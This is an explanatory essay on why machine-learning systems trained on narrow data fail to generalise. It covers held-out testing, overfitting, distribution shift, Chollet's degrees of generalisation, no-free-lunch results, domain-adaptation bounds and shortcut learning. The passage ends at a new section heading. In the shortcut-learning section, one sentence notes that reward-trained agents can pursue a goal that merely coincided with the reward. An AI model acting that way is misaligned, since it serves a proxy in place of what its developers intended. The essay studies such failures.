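# Why AI systems trained on narrow tasks fail to generalise, and how general intelligence could be specified and measured

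## Training data, test scores and what they measure

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules from examples or practice, instead of having engineers write each rule. Most of the AI systems people now use were built this way, including those that recognise faces, translate, play games and write software. Developers choose the examples and a numerical measure of success, then run a procedure that improves the system's score. A system can score very well and still fail on cases that look to a person much like the examples it learned from.

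In AI research, *generalisation* means succeeding on cases that were not in the training data. A system that generalised across everything people can do would have general intelligence, as people usually use the term. Both ideas are harder to define precisely than they sound, and much of the difficulty comes from how systems are trained and tested.

### Fitting a model to examples

Suppose a postal service wants a program that reads handwritten digits. It collects many small images of digits, and people label each one from 0 to 9. A *model* is a mathematical function, f, that takes an image x and returns an answer f(x). The answer also depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A neural network, the kind of model behind almost all recent AI, can have from a few thousand to many billions of parameters.

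Developers then choose a *loss*, a rule that turns one answer into a number for how wrong it was. For predicting a quantity, a common choice is the squared error: a prediction of 7 where the truth is 10 costs 9. A digit reader usually returns a probability for each of the ten digits, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct one, so that 90% on the right digit costs about 0.1 and 1% costs about 4.6. The average over all n training examples is the training error:

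training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the correct label of example i.

Training uses a procedure called gradient descent. The computer takes a handful of examples, works out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next handful. Nothing in the procedure refers to pen strokes or the post, so it keeps any change that lowers the loss, whatever the reason the change works.

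Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. *Post-training* then trains the model to perform tasks and follow instructions, and much of this training uses rewards.

### Fitting an agent to reward

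Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an *agent*, without a list of correct answers. The agent chooses actions in an *environment*, such as a game or a set of programming problems with an automatic checker, and receives a *reward*. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the agent's parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

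Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a current training practice to Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model may take thousands of actions before it produces a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every action in the attempt. In this simple form, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over. Developers can add a *value function*, which estimates partway through how well the attempt is going. For example, a chess player who has just lost a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong.

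An agent learns from its environment as the digit reader learns from its examples, and its training is limited in the same way, because it practises only in situations that the environment produces. For a long time, researchers also tested agents in those same situations. François Chollet called this a stark problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and dated the growing awareness of it to about 2017.

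### What a held-out test set estimates

A low training error does not by itself show whether a model will generalise. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students who prepare for an exam with old papers. One memorises every answer. The other has a poor memory but learns the patterns and gets 90% right. If the exam repeats old questions, the first student scores 100%. If the questions are new, the second may still score 90%, while the first may be unable to answer any. A sufficiently flexible model can likewise memorise all its training data, even if the labels are random. Deep neural networks are that flexible, though in practice they often generalise well anyway.

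Developers therefore keep back some examples, the *held-out test set*, and score the finished model on those. What they want to know is the generalisation error, the average loss over all the cases that the source of the data could produce:

generalisation error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [loss(y, f(x))]

Here P is the probability distribution from which examples come, and E is the average over it. Nobody can calculate this average loss, because nobody knows P. But if the test examples are random draws from P, their average loss is an unbiased estimate of it. As in an opinion poll, any one estimate may be too high or too low, but the estimates are correct on average. The test estimate is unbiased because the developers fixed the model before the test examples came in. The training examples don't give an unbiased estimate, because training adjusted the parameters to fit them.

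The estimate can be very precise. MNIST is a collection of modern handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, classifies 99.18% of the test images correctly. With 10,000 test images, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 0.09 of a percentage point.

A model *overfits* when it fits features of particular training items that do not recur elsewhere. Memorising the items is the extreme case. In curve fitting, the classic example, a polynomial with enough terms can pass through every training point exactly and swing wildly in between. In one example from the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, training error kept falling as the polynomials grew more complex, but a fifth-order curve did best on points held back from the fit,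 and a ninth-order curve was clearly overfitting. Overfitting is hard to define exactly. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook counts a model as overfitting if some alternative has a higher training error and a lower generalisation error, but according to the Edinburgh notes, almost every model anyone has ever fitted would meet that description.

Developers can overfit a test set too, without training on it. They try a variant, look at the test score, keep the variant if the score went up, and repeat. Each look does little harm, but the effects add up. To avoid this, developers usually choose between variants using a third portion of the data, the *validation set*, and leave the test set untouched until the end. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, shows a public leaderboard based on one test set and decides the final ranking with another. The University of Edinburgh notes describe a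 competitor, Greg Park, who understood overfitting but still climbed to second place on the public leaderboard and finished below one of the simple baselines in the final ranking.

### The same-source assumption

The poll works only if the sample comes from the population in question. In machine learning, the corresponding assumption is that training cases, test cases and future cases are all independent draws from the same distribution P. Statisticians call such draws "independent and identically distributed", or IID. The distribution that the training cases come from is called the *training distribution*.

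A network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits correctly reads 58.80% of digits from Swedish church records, even after stray marks are removed and the digits are rescaled to MNIST's format. Priests wrote these records with dip pens between 1895 and 1970, in Gothic, copperplate and cursive hands. A network of the same design trained on 6,600 digits from the records correctly reads 98.60% of others from the same records. The old digits are therefore learnable, but they differ from the MNIST digits that the first network learned from.

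The figure of 99.18% was correct for modern digits, but it could not predict accuracy on the church records. The standard error of 0.09 points covers only random variation in sampling from one source, not the effect of changing the source. Even a test set of ten million modern digits would not measure that effect.

The University of Edinburgh notes call the assumption that training data and future cases come from the same distribution "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes and future cases come from somewhere slightly different. But some assumption is necessary. Dive into Deep Learning points out that we can learn nothing about one distribution from data drawn from another unless we assume something about how the two are related. Research on *distribution shift*, which is any difference between training situations and later ones, is largely a search for weaker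 assumptions that still support a prediction.

### Benchmarks, and narrow and broad success

Researchers use test scores to compare methods across projects. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a *benchmark* as one or more datasets, together with a metric, that a research community has adopted as a shared basis for comparison. The dataset specifies one or more tasks, and the *metric* summarises a system's successes and failures on them as a single number. ImageNet, for instance, consists of labelled photographs, and a common metric for it is the share that a system labels correctly. In reinforcement learning, games such as Go and StarCraft have served the same purpose.

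The benchmark format took shape in the 1980s, in work on speech recognition and machine translation with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Competitors used a public training set to work on practical, narrowly defined tasks, and a referee scored their entries. The format's standing has grown since, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating machine-learning models, to the point that a new algorithm is justified largely by beating the previous best score.

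In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt distinguishes the ranking of models from their scores. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies, however, do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A benchmark of this kind can therefore identify the better method but mislead about how well a trained model will do on other data. For language models, Hardt considers even the ranking doubtful. Developers train them on large parts of the web, so an evaluator cannot tell how much of the training data resembled the test, and a worse model can rank higher because its developers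 happened to include more such material.

Success is narrow when a system does well on one task, with cases from one source. Broad success extends over many tasks and sources, including some that the developers never planned for. Chollet calls task-specific performance a perfectly appropriate measure if, and only if, handling the task as specified is all that anyone wants from the system. A machine that sorts modern post, for example, doesn't need to read Gothic numerals. But a household robot will have to work in kitchens its makers have never been in, so its score in known kitchens is not a sufficient measure. Adding more tasks to the benchmark helps only to a limited extent. Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset, however large, is finite and specific, so it cannot represent something as open-ended as "language understanding".

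### What a chess player has shown

We often infer broad ability from narrow success in people, and Chollet uses chess to explain why this is reasonable for people but not for machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, or with a predisposition for chess in particular. A person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that could have gone into many other skills, so their skill is evidence of that ability. A program's engineers may instead have written chess knowledge into it, or let it practise on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. With enough built-in knowledge or enough data, Chollet argues, developers can produce as much skill as they like at a chosen task.

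*Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review of research on chess, music and memory training, reports that chess players score half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability, and that stronger players tend to score higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, the average chess player outscores about 69% of non-players. That difference is real, but it is a poor basis for judging any one person. Chollet's argument doesn't require chess players to have above-average cognitive ability, because anyone who has learned chess has shown an ability to learn.

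The link is also weak evidence of what chess practice does for a person. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* suggests that abler people may instead be more likely to take up the game and excel at it, and reports that researchers on skill transfer are rather sceptical that chess improves thinking in general. If they are right, the benefits of narrow practice stay fairly narrow in people too, and strong players already had their general ability before they took up chess.

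An old complaint against this line of thought is that sceptics keep changing the standard for intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that the complaint confuses a process with its product, because the intelligence a chess program displays is that of the researchers who made it. I find this convincing for a program whose rules people wrote by hand, but less so for one that learns by playing against itself, because some of the process then takes place in the machine. For such a program, it matters how much practice it needed and what else it could learn, and Chollet's formal definition of intelligence tries to capture both.

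In November 2025, Sutskever gave Patel a newer version of the contrast. One student practises competitive programming (solving algorithm puzzles in contests) for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever thought that AI models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find and then on generated variations. He said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This was a judgement he gave in conversation, unsupported by a measurement, and it predates the current generation of models.

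Two questions remain. Why do systems optimised for one score on one source of data so often succeed there but fail at anything else? And what could developers optimise or measure instead if we want the ability a person uses to learn chess?

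## What it means for a system to generalise

A claim that a system generalises is incomplete until we know what data the system learned from, what cases it then succeeded on, and whether it or its developers had seen such cases before. For example, a spam filter trained on the email that a company's current customers receive may work on their future email but fail on a new customer's. If it also works for the new customer, this may be partly because an engineer knew what email such customers receive and wrote a rule for it.

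For decades, researchers in language processing left most of this unstated. They tested systems on data split at random from the training data, so a system counted as generalising if it succeeded on new examples of the same kind. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 within a year. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with excellent scores on random splits failed on text from another genre, on longer sentences or on slightly different versions of the same task. These results made the need for other tests obvious. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers that used such tests and found no real agreement on what good generalisation is or which kinds matter.

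### Three ways for data to change

Let x be a message and y its correct label, "spam" or "wanted". A new customer's email can differ from the training email in three basic ways.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), the mix of messages | p(y given x), the right label for each message | The customer is an architect and gets email about planning permits, but agrees with everyone else about what is spam |
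| Label shift | p(y), the share of spam | p(x given y), what spam and wanted email look like | The customer has a new address and gets very little spam |
| Concept shift | p(y given x), the right label for a message | Possibly p(x) | The customer is a travel agent and wants the flight offers that others mark as spam |

Covariate shift can harm a filter because the filter has learned from a limited sample of messages and must extrapolate to all others. A filter that had the right answer for every possible message would be unaffected. The Swedish church records are roughly an example of covariate shift, since a 7 in copperplate is still a 7, but the network had learned from modern 7s.

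Label shift is less intuitive because it changes the probability that a message is spam even though spam looks the same. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of wanted email. If half of all email is spam, a message with the phrase is spam with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005), or about 95%. For a customer with only 5% spam, the probability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0095), or about 51%. A filter that still used the 95% figure would throw away a lot of wanted email. An engineer who knows the new share of spam can correct this without labelling any messages.

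Concept shift is worse because the old labels are wrong for the travel agent. More of the old data can't help, so somebody has to provide new labels.

Shifts also occur together. When a doctor asks a chatbot about a new drug for an unfamiliar group of patients, the facts needed, the population and perhaps the form of the question all change. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, and argue that methods designed for one kind of shift perform worse when several coincide.

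### New combinations and new tasks

All three definitions assume that the system's job stays the same. A new case can require something that no training example did, even when all its parts are familiar. Suppose the filter's training email included parcel-delivery scams in English and ordinary email in Spanish, but no parcel scams in Spanish. Recognising a Spanish parcel scam would be *compositional generalisation*, which Hupkes and colleagues define as systematically recombining learned elements to get the correct output for new inputs made from those elements. People do this when they understand a sentence they have never heard before.

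Compositional generalisation is easiest to test when inputs and outputs are clearly separate, as in translation. A model that only predicts text has no such separation between a sentence and its meaning. As of 2022, Hupkes and colleagues knew of few systematic attempts to test compositional generalisation in language models.

Generalising to a wholly new task is a bigger step. Our spam filter can't write a reply, however well it classifies messages, because it outputs only a probability of spam. Language models can attempt any task that someone can put into words, and this has changed how researchers study generalisation across tasks. They used to train a model on several tasks together and check whether learning one helped with another. Later, they pretrained a model on general text and then *fine-tuned* it (trained it further) on each task. More recently, they have described the task in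 the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, without changing the model's parameters. Hupkes and colleagues point out that researchers in the fine-tuning studies usually scored each task on a random split, so a model could adapt to many tasks without showing that it generalised within any of them.

Mathematical theory covers only a small part of generalisation. According to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), the main theories deal with training and test data from the same source, and there are no general guarantees for other data. The theories also concentrate on forming a rule from examples, and offer much less on extending an existing rule to new situations or adapting it by analogy.

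### Degrees of generalisation, and whose knowledge counts

In 2019, Chollet proposed a rough scale of generalisation, with systems that face no uncertainty at the bottom. On his account, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible position does not generalise, because no position is new to the program or its author. A sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness doesn't generalise either, even though it works on lists that nobody has sorted before.

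*Local generalisation*, or robustness, is success on new cases from a known source after learning from many examples from that source. Chollet's example is a classifier that learns from many labelled 150-by-150-pixel photographs of cats and dogs and can then tell cats from dogs in new photographs of the same kind. He thought machine learning had been concerned with this form of generalisation since the 1950s.

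*Broad generalisation*, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A robot would show it by walking into a random kitchen and making a cup of coffee, a test that Chollet credits to Wozniak. *Extreme generalisation* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. In 2019, Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species. He calls extreme generalisation across the range of human experience "generality", and admits that it is general only in a limited sense.

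The boundaries between kinds of generalisation depend on what counts as a new task. CoinRun, a video game that researchers used to test agents, generates levels that an agent has never played. Chollet still classes success on these levels as local generalisation, because they come from the same generator as the levels the agent has already played.

Chollet also distinguishes between what is new to a system and what is new to its developer. Suppose an engineer studies a thousand photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program has no training data, so every photograph is new to it, including the thousand the engineer used. *System-centric generalisation* is success on cases the system has not met, and the usual generalisation error measures this. *Developer-aware generalisation* is success on cases that neither the system nor its developer has met, so the engineer's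 thousand photographs don't count. Chollet notes that the two are equivalent if we treat the developer as part of the system.

Chollet therefore thinks a long list of tasks is not enough to test flexibility. Developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare a system for each one, as they can for chess, so the tasks need to be new to both the system and its developers. He says people pass this stricter test as well as the weaker one, because we handle situations that no human met during our evolution.

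The stricter test is much harder to apply to a large language model than to a cat classifier. No engineer has read all of the training text, so a problem can be new to everyone at the company and still be in the data. Developers may also have commissioned thousands of similar exercises, so that the model is thoroughly prepared even if the exact problem is new. Today's language models attempt many more kinds of task than any system did in 2019, but to place them on Chollet's scale we would also need to know which tasks their developers prepared them for.

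### Why no learner can do without assumptions

Wolpert (1996) argued in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that no learning procedure, however clever, can generalise well whatever the world is like. This is one of several results called "no free lunch". A very small case shows why.

A function that takes three bits and answers yes or no has 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. A learner sees that the correct answer is no for the four inputs that begin with 0 and yes for 100 and 101. Four functions fit these six answers, and they differ only on 110 and 111. A sensible learner concludes that the answer is yes whenever the first bit is 1, while a perverse one predicts no for both remaining inputs.

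| True answers for 110 and 111 | Sensible learner (yes, yes) | Perverse learner (no, no) |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 2 right |
| yes, no | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| no, yes | 1 of 2 right | 1 of 2 right |
| no, no | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other pair of predictions also averages 50%, because each prediction agrees with two of the four functions. This holds whichever six answers the learner saw, so every learner averages 50% on unseen inputs over all 256 functions.

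The restriction to unseen inputs matters because a learner that only remembers the six answers gets, on average, seven of all eight inputs right. Ordinary generalisation error can include test cases that repeat training cases, whereas Wolpert measured *off-training-set* error, which excludes them. He showed that a low training error, a large training set and a restricted set of possible rules do not together guarantee a low off-training-set error with high probability.

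Wolpert compared cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-back data, with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one that does worst. Loosely speaking, he found that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation for as many possible targets as it does worse. This holds when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but not for every loss function. With squared error, for instance, some algorithms have an advantage without any assumption about the target.

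The obvious objection is that the average gives every function equal weight, while in the world some functions are more common than others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. For strings of any given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Labels drawn uniformly at random therefore almost always have no pattern to learn.

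Goldblum and colleagues show that real datasets are different. They trained neural networks on a range of tables and images and used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed version was much smaller than a plain list of the labels, even counting the network and the decompression program. They also rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays, into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and could still prove that these networks would do better than chance on new cases from the same source. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences with short formulas, and so did untrained versions of it with random parameters.

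This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out a general-purpose learner. If most problems worth solving have simple structure, one learner with a preference for simplicity can do well on many of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of general intelligence uses a related idea, giving more weight to simpler environments. But the reply depends on the assumption that the patterns in the datasets we have collected are typical of those we will meet. Our evidence for that comes from past data, so it would not satisfy anyone who, like David Hume, doubts that the past is a guide to the future.

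It also doesn't address distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems that a learner can't solve from test cases that come from a different source than the training data. A learner can be very well suited to real-world problems and still fail on the architect's email.

### A limit on the damage from a shift

What would we need to know to promise that the filter will work for a new customer? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave an answer for yes/no classification. They call the training distribution the *source* and the new one the *target*. Leaving out a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow, their result is:

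target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + best joint error

The source error is the filter's error rate on email like its training email. The *best joint error* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule available to the learner achieves. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of source email and some fraction of target email. The *divergence* is twice the largest difference between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules.

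The proof takes three steps. Call the filter h and the best joint rule h*.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement on the target is at most half the divergence above their rate on the source.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

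If the filter's source error is 0.02, the divergence is 0.30 and the best joint error is 0.05, then the target error is at most 0.02 + 0.30/2 + 0.05 = 0.22. A filter that is wrong on 2% of the old customers' email could therefore be wrong on as much as 22% of the new customer's. It might be wrong on only 3%, because 22% is an upper limit.

Before the new customer signs up, the developer knows only the 0.02. Developers can estimate divergence without labels by training a second classifier to tell source email from target email. The more accurate this classifier is, the greater the divergence. But training it requires a sample of the target email, which isn't available before the customer signs up. Even with a sample, the estimate that Ben-David and colleagues used can err only by being too low, and the promise requires a figure that is certain not to be too low.

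The best joint error is even harder to measure, because that requires labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough target labels wouldn't need to adapt an old classifier. Concept shift also weakens the limit by raising this term. If two customers received identical email and disagreed about every message, any rule's error rates for the two customers would add up to 1, and the limit would be useless.

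Their own experiment classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They assumed that the best joint error was small, because people praise books and kitchen equipment in much the same words. With clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews was so large that the formula could not guarantee even coin-toss accuracy. More distant sources did produce higher errors, so the formula was still useful for ranking sources.

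The same paper later gives a formula for mixing source and target data in training. With figures close to those for the reviews, the formula gives the source data no weight once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, however much source data is available. Many methods for training on shifted data are designed to reduce one of the terms in the limit, usually the divergence.

### When the training data are much of the internet

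Ben-David and colleagues could compare the reviews used for training with those used for testing, but the training data of a large language model is often secret. Wang and colleagues call a training distribution unobservable if no sample of it is available, and partially observable if outsiders have only summary statistics or an unrepresentative part. The training distributions of proprietary models usually fall into one of these two groups. Secrecy makes even simple tests harder to interpret. Psychologists test whether children have learned a rule of grammar by asking them to inflect an invented word such as "wug". Hupkes and colleagues point out that without access to a model's training data, nobody can be sure that an invented word is new to it.

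Such models also have a separate training distribution for each stage of pretraining and post-training. Wang and colleagues therefore define an input as *out-of-distribution* (OOD) relative to a particular stage. A programming request in an odd format may closely resemble the pretraining text but be unlike any of the later examples of instructions and answers. If the model fails on that request, it probably had the knowledge but didn't follow the instruction.

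Researchers used to test image models by training them on a fixed list of categories and testing them on others. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that this no longer works for models trained on images and text from across the web, because those models have no fixed list and nobody can verify that a category is missing. They instead look for objects that such a model has probably learned poorly, such as a minor object in the background or a familiar one in an unusual form. To find these, they use several models to score how well each image matches the name of an object in it, and look for abnormally low scores or rankings. They label an example hard if the models agree that it is an outlier and simple if they disagree, and people check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and all ten models they tested did noticeably worse on it than on ordinary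 examples.

This comes close to defining "far from the training data" as "hard for models", which would make poor performance partly a result of the definition. Lin and colleagues try to answer this objection by checking their examples against the training data of open models, and they found negligible overlap. That evidence is useful, but it is not available for closed models.

When researchers have the training text, they can measure how closely a model follows it. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compares the model with a simple predictor. For each word, the predictor finds the longest run of immediately preceding words that also occurs in the training text, and calculates probabilities from counts of what came next there. The measure is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's. A high correlation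 means the model's predictions follow the statistics of its training text, and a low one means something else contributes to them.

Finding a test question in the training data does not prove that the model memorised the answer. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of a training item that asks for 2¹⁰⁰. A model that answers correctly may be recalling the item or doing the arithmetic. The cleanest test is to train one model with the item and another without it. If both answer correctly, the answer didn't depend on having seen the item. This comparison measures *counterfactual memorisation*, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) treats as more rigorous than checking whether a model can complete a passage from its training data. Because it requires training the model again, the paper proposes comparing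 probabilities within a single trained model instead. This takes less compute but, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't directly show what the model would do if it hadn't seen the item.

Some inputs require facts that a model cannot derive from its training data, however closely the inputs resemble that data. For example, a model trained last year cannot have learned the result of yesterday's election. Wang and colleagues argue that if such a fact is missing from all the available data, changing the model's parameters cannot supply it, and that the system has to look it up. A model with a search engine may therefore answer a question that the same model could not answer without one, so a claim about generalisation also has to specify which tools count as part of the system.

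## How a model that fits its data can learn the wrong rule

Training data almost always fit more than one rule. The developer has a particular rule in mind, but gradient descent tends to reach the rules that are easiest to learn. If a model learns an easier rule that also fits the data, it gets an excellent score on a test set from the same source, but fails on inputs where that rule and the intended one give different answers.

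### Cows on grass and camels on sand

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs, half of cows on grass and half of camels on sand. The developer trains a network on 800 of them and holds back the other 200. One rule that fits all the photographs is to classify the animal by its shape. Another is to label a photograph "cow" whenever the ground is green, regardless of the animal. The developer then pastes the same animals onto grass or sand at random.

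| Picture | Shape rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Right | Right |
| Camel on sand | Right | Right |
| Cow on sand | Right | Wrong |
| Camel on grass | Right | Wrong |
| Score on the 200 held-out pictures | 100% | 100% |
| Expected score with random backgrounds | 100% | 50% |

The held-out pictures include no cow on sand, so testing on them does not reveal the risk of failure. Ben-David and colleagues' formula can reveal it, but applying the formula requires the new pictures. The two rules always agree on the old pictures and disagree on half of the new ones, so if these are the only rules the network can learn, the divergence is 1. The source error and the best joint error are both zero. The target error can therefore be as high as 50%, which is the background rule's error on the new pictures.

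Real collections usually contain some exceptions to the background rule, but a few may not be enough for a developer to reject it. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 animals appear on the wrong background, so the rule scores about 99%. A network that uses shape might misclassify some animals photographed from behind and score 97%. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring network would keep the one that fails on random backgrounds.

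*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of failure shortcut learning. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training distribution but relies on a cue that fails elsewhere. Agents trained by reward can fail similarly, by pursuing a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training.

The hospital where an X-ray was taken can be a less obvious cue than grass. Suppose one hospital provides 1,000 chest X-rays, 400 of them from patients with pneumonia, and another provides 1,000 with only 20. A network that can recognise the hospital, perhaps from a mark in the corner of the image, can rate everyone from the first hospital as more likely to have pneumonia. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random, the network ranks them correctly about 79% of the time, counting ties as half, without using the lungs.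 Within either hospital, it does no better than chance.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on X-rays from outside sites. They used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health, and trained models on several groups of images. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, which used COVID-19 X-rays, reports that most developers didn't test their models on X-rays from outside sites and so often overlooked poor generalisation.

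Two networks can learn different rules from identical data. Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order, and a number called the *random seed* determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that models that differed only in their seeds scored alike on ordinary tests but diverged on *stress tests*, which are sets of cases that researchers choose to expose particular weaknesses. *Underspecification* means that many different learned rules score equally well on the available data. With our cows and camels, one seed might produce a network that relies mostly on shape and another seed one that relies mostly on grass, and the developer would have no reason to prefer either.

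The models in these studies are long out of date, but researchers have since found the same problem in newer kinds of model, including small language models.

### Why one cue wins

A very simple model shows how a cue can influence the answer more than another cue without being more reliable. Suppose each picture has 1,000 pixels, 900 of background and 100 of animal. Each pixel is a number, +1 if it looks like part of a cow picture and −1 if it looks like part of a camel picture. The model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive.

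All the weights start at zero. In the training pictures every pixel matches the label, so each step of gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount. If the weights have all reached w, then:

total = w × (900 × background + 100 × animal)

where "background" and "animal" are each +1 or −1. For a cow on sand, the total is w × (−900 + 100) = −800w, so the model answers "camel". The background wins because there is more of it. Once the training answers are confidently correct, hardly any loss remains, and further training does little to correct the balance.

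Researchers call a cue more *available* if a model can extract it more easily. A big patch of colour is more available than a small one. Shape has a further disadvantage in real photographs, because the network has to combine many pixels to detect it. Models also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. Goldblum and colleagues relied on a preference for simplicity in their reply to the no-free-lunch theorem. This preference helps when the true rule is the simplest one that fits the data, but when a shortcut is simpler, the model can learn the shortcut instead.

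In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) found that models tended to learn a simple wrong rule. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that move from one state to another. In one kind of world, "right" always undoes "left", so if left leads from state 1 to state 2, right leads from 2 back to 1. They trained models on 95% of the moves and tested them on the other 5%, chosen so that every answer could be worked out from the training moves and the world's rule.

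With ordinary training, models fitted the moves they had seen but did no better than chance on the rest. This happened with several network designs and several kinds of rule. The only exception was a world where the two actions had the same effect. In the other worlds, 64% of the wrong answers would follow from treating two different actions as if they had the same effect, which the training data contradicted at almost every state.

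### When a general rule replaces memorised answers

In these worlds, a model can reach a perfect training score by memorising each move. Detkov and Thomson made memorising harder by changing the input. In ordinary training on two-step paths, the model receives the starting state, the first action, the middle state and the second action, and predicts the final state. It needs only the middle state and the second action, so a memorised list of moves is enough. Their "compositional training" leaves out the middle state, so the model has to combine the two actions internally.

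The paths were identical, but average accuracy on unseen moves was now 96% for three kinds of rule: one action undoing another, two actions having the same result in either order, and one action being equivalent to two others in sequence. In the left-and-right world, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) learned all the training moves within 1,200 training steps but took about 16,000 to reach 50% on unseen moves.

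Researchers call this kind of delay *grokking*. A model fits its training data perfectly, but only much later starts to succeed on new cases. One proposed explanation is that training often penalises large parameters. Memorising thousands of separate answers requires larger parameters than learning one rule that produces them all, so the penalty gradually pushes the model towards the rule, even after it gets every training answer right.

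Longer training doesn't always produce a general rule. Under ordinary training, Detkov and Thomson's models still failed with larger networks, larger worlds and more compute. Neither ordinary nor compositional training worked in worlds where repeating an action three, four or five times led back to the start. Compositional training was more accurate when more training moves illustrated the rule, and less accurate when an answer depended on first inferring another unseen move. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of the moves right when they followed directly from the training data, but only 49% when they needed one more round of inference. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%.

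Detkov and Thomson then tested models in a simulated 3D room, where stepping forward and then right usually leads to the same place as stepping right and then forward. On unseen moves that depend on this, a model with ordinary training picked the correct next image 51% of the time, compared with 44% for shifting the picture's pixels and 93% for a model with compositional training.

They also trained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. Some models read sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" and got an average of 1% of the unseen facts right. Others read sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" and got 73% of the unseen grandparents right. The second phrasing nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed such hints from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, so part of the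 73% may be due to the hints. No phrasing taught the models to infer a child from a parent, which is harder because a parent can have several children.

### A model that predicts orbits

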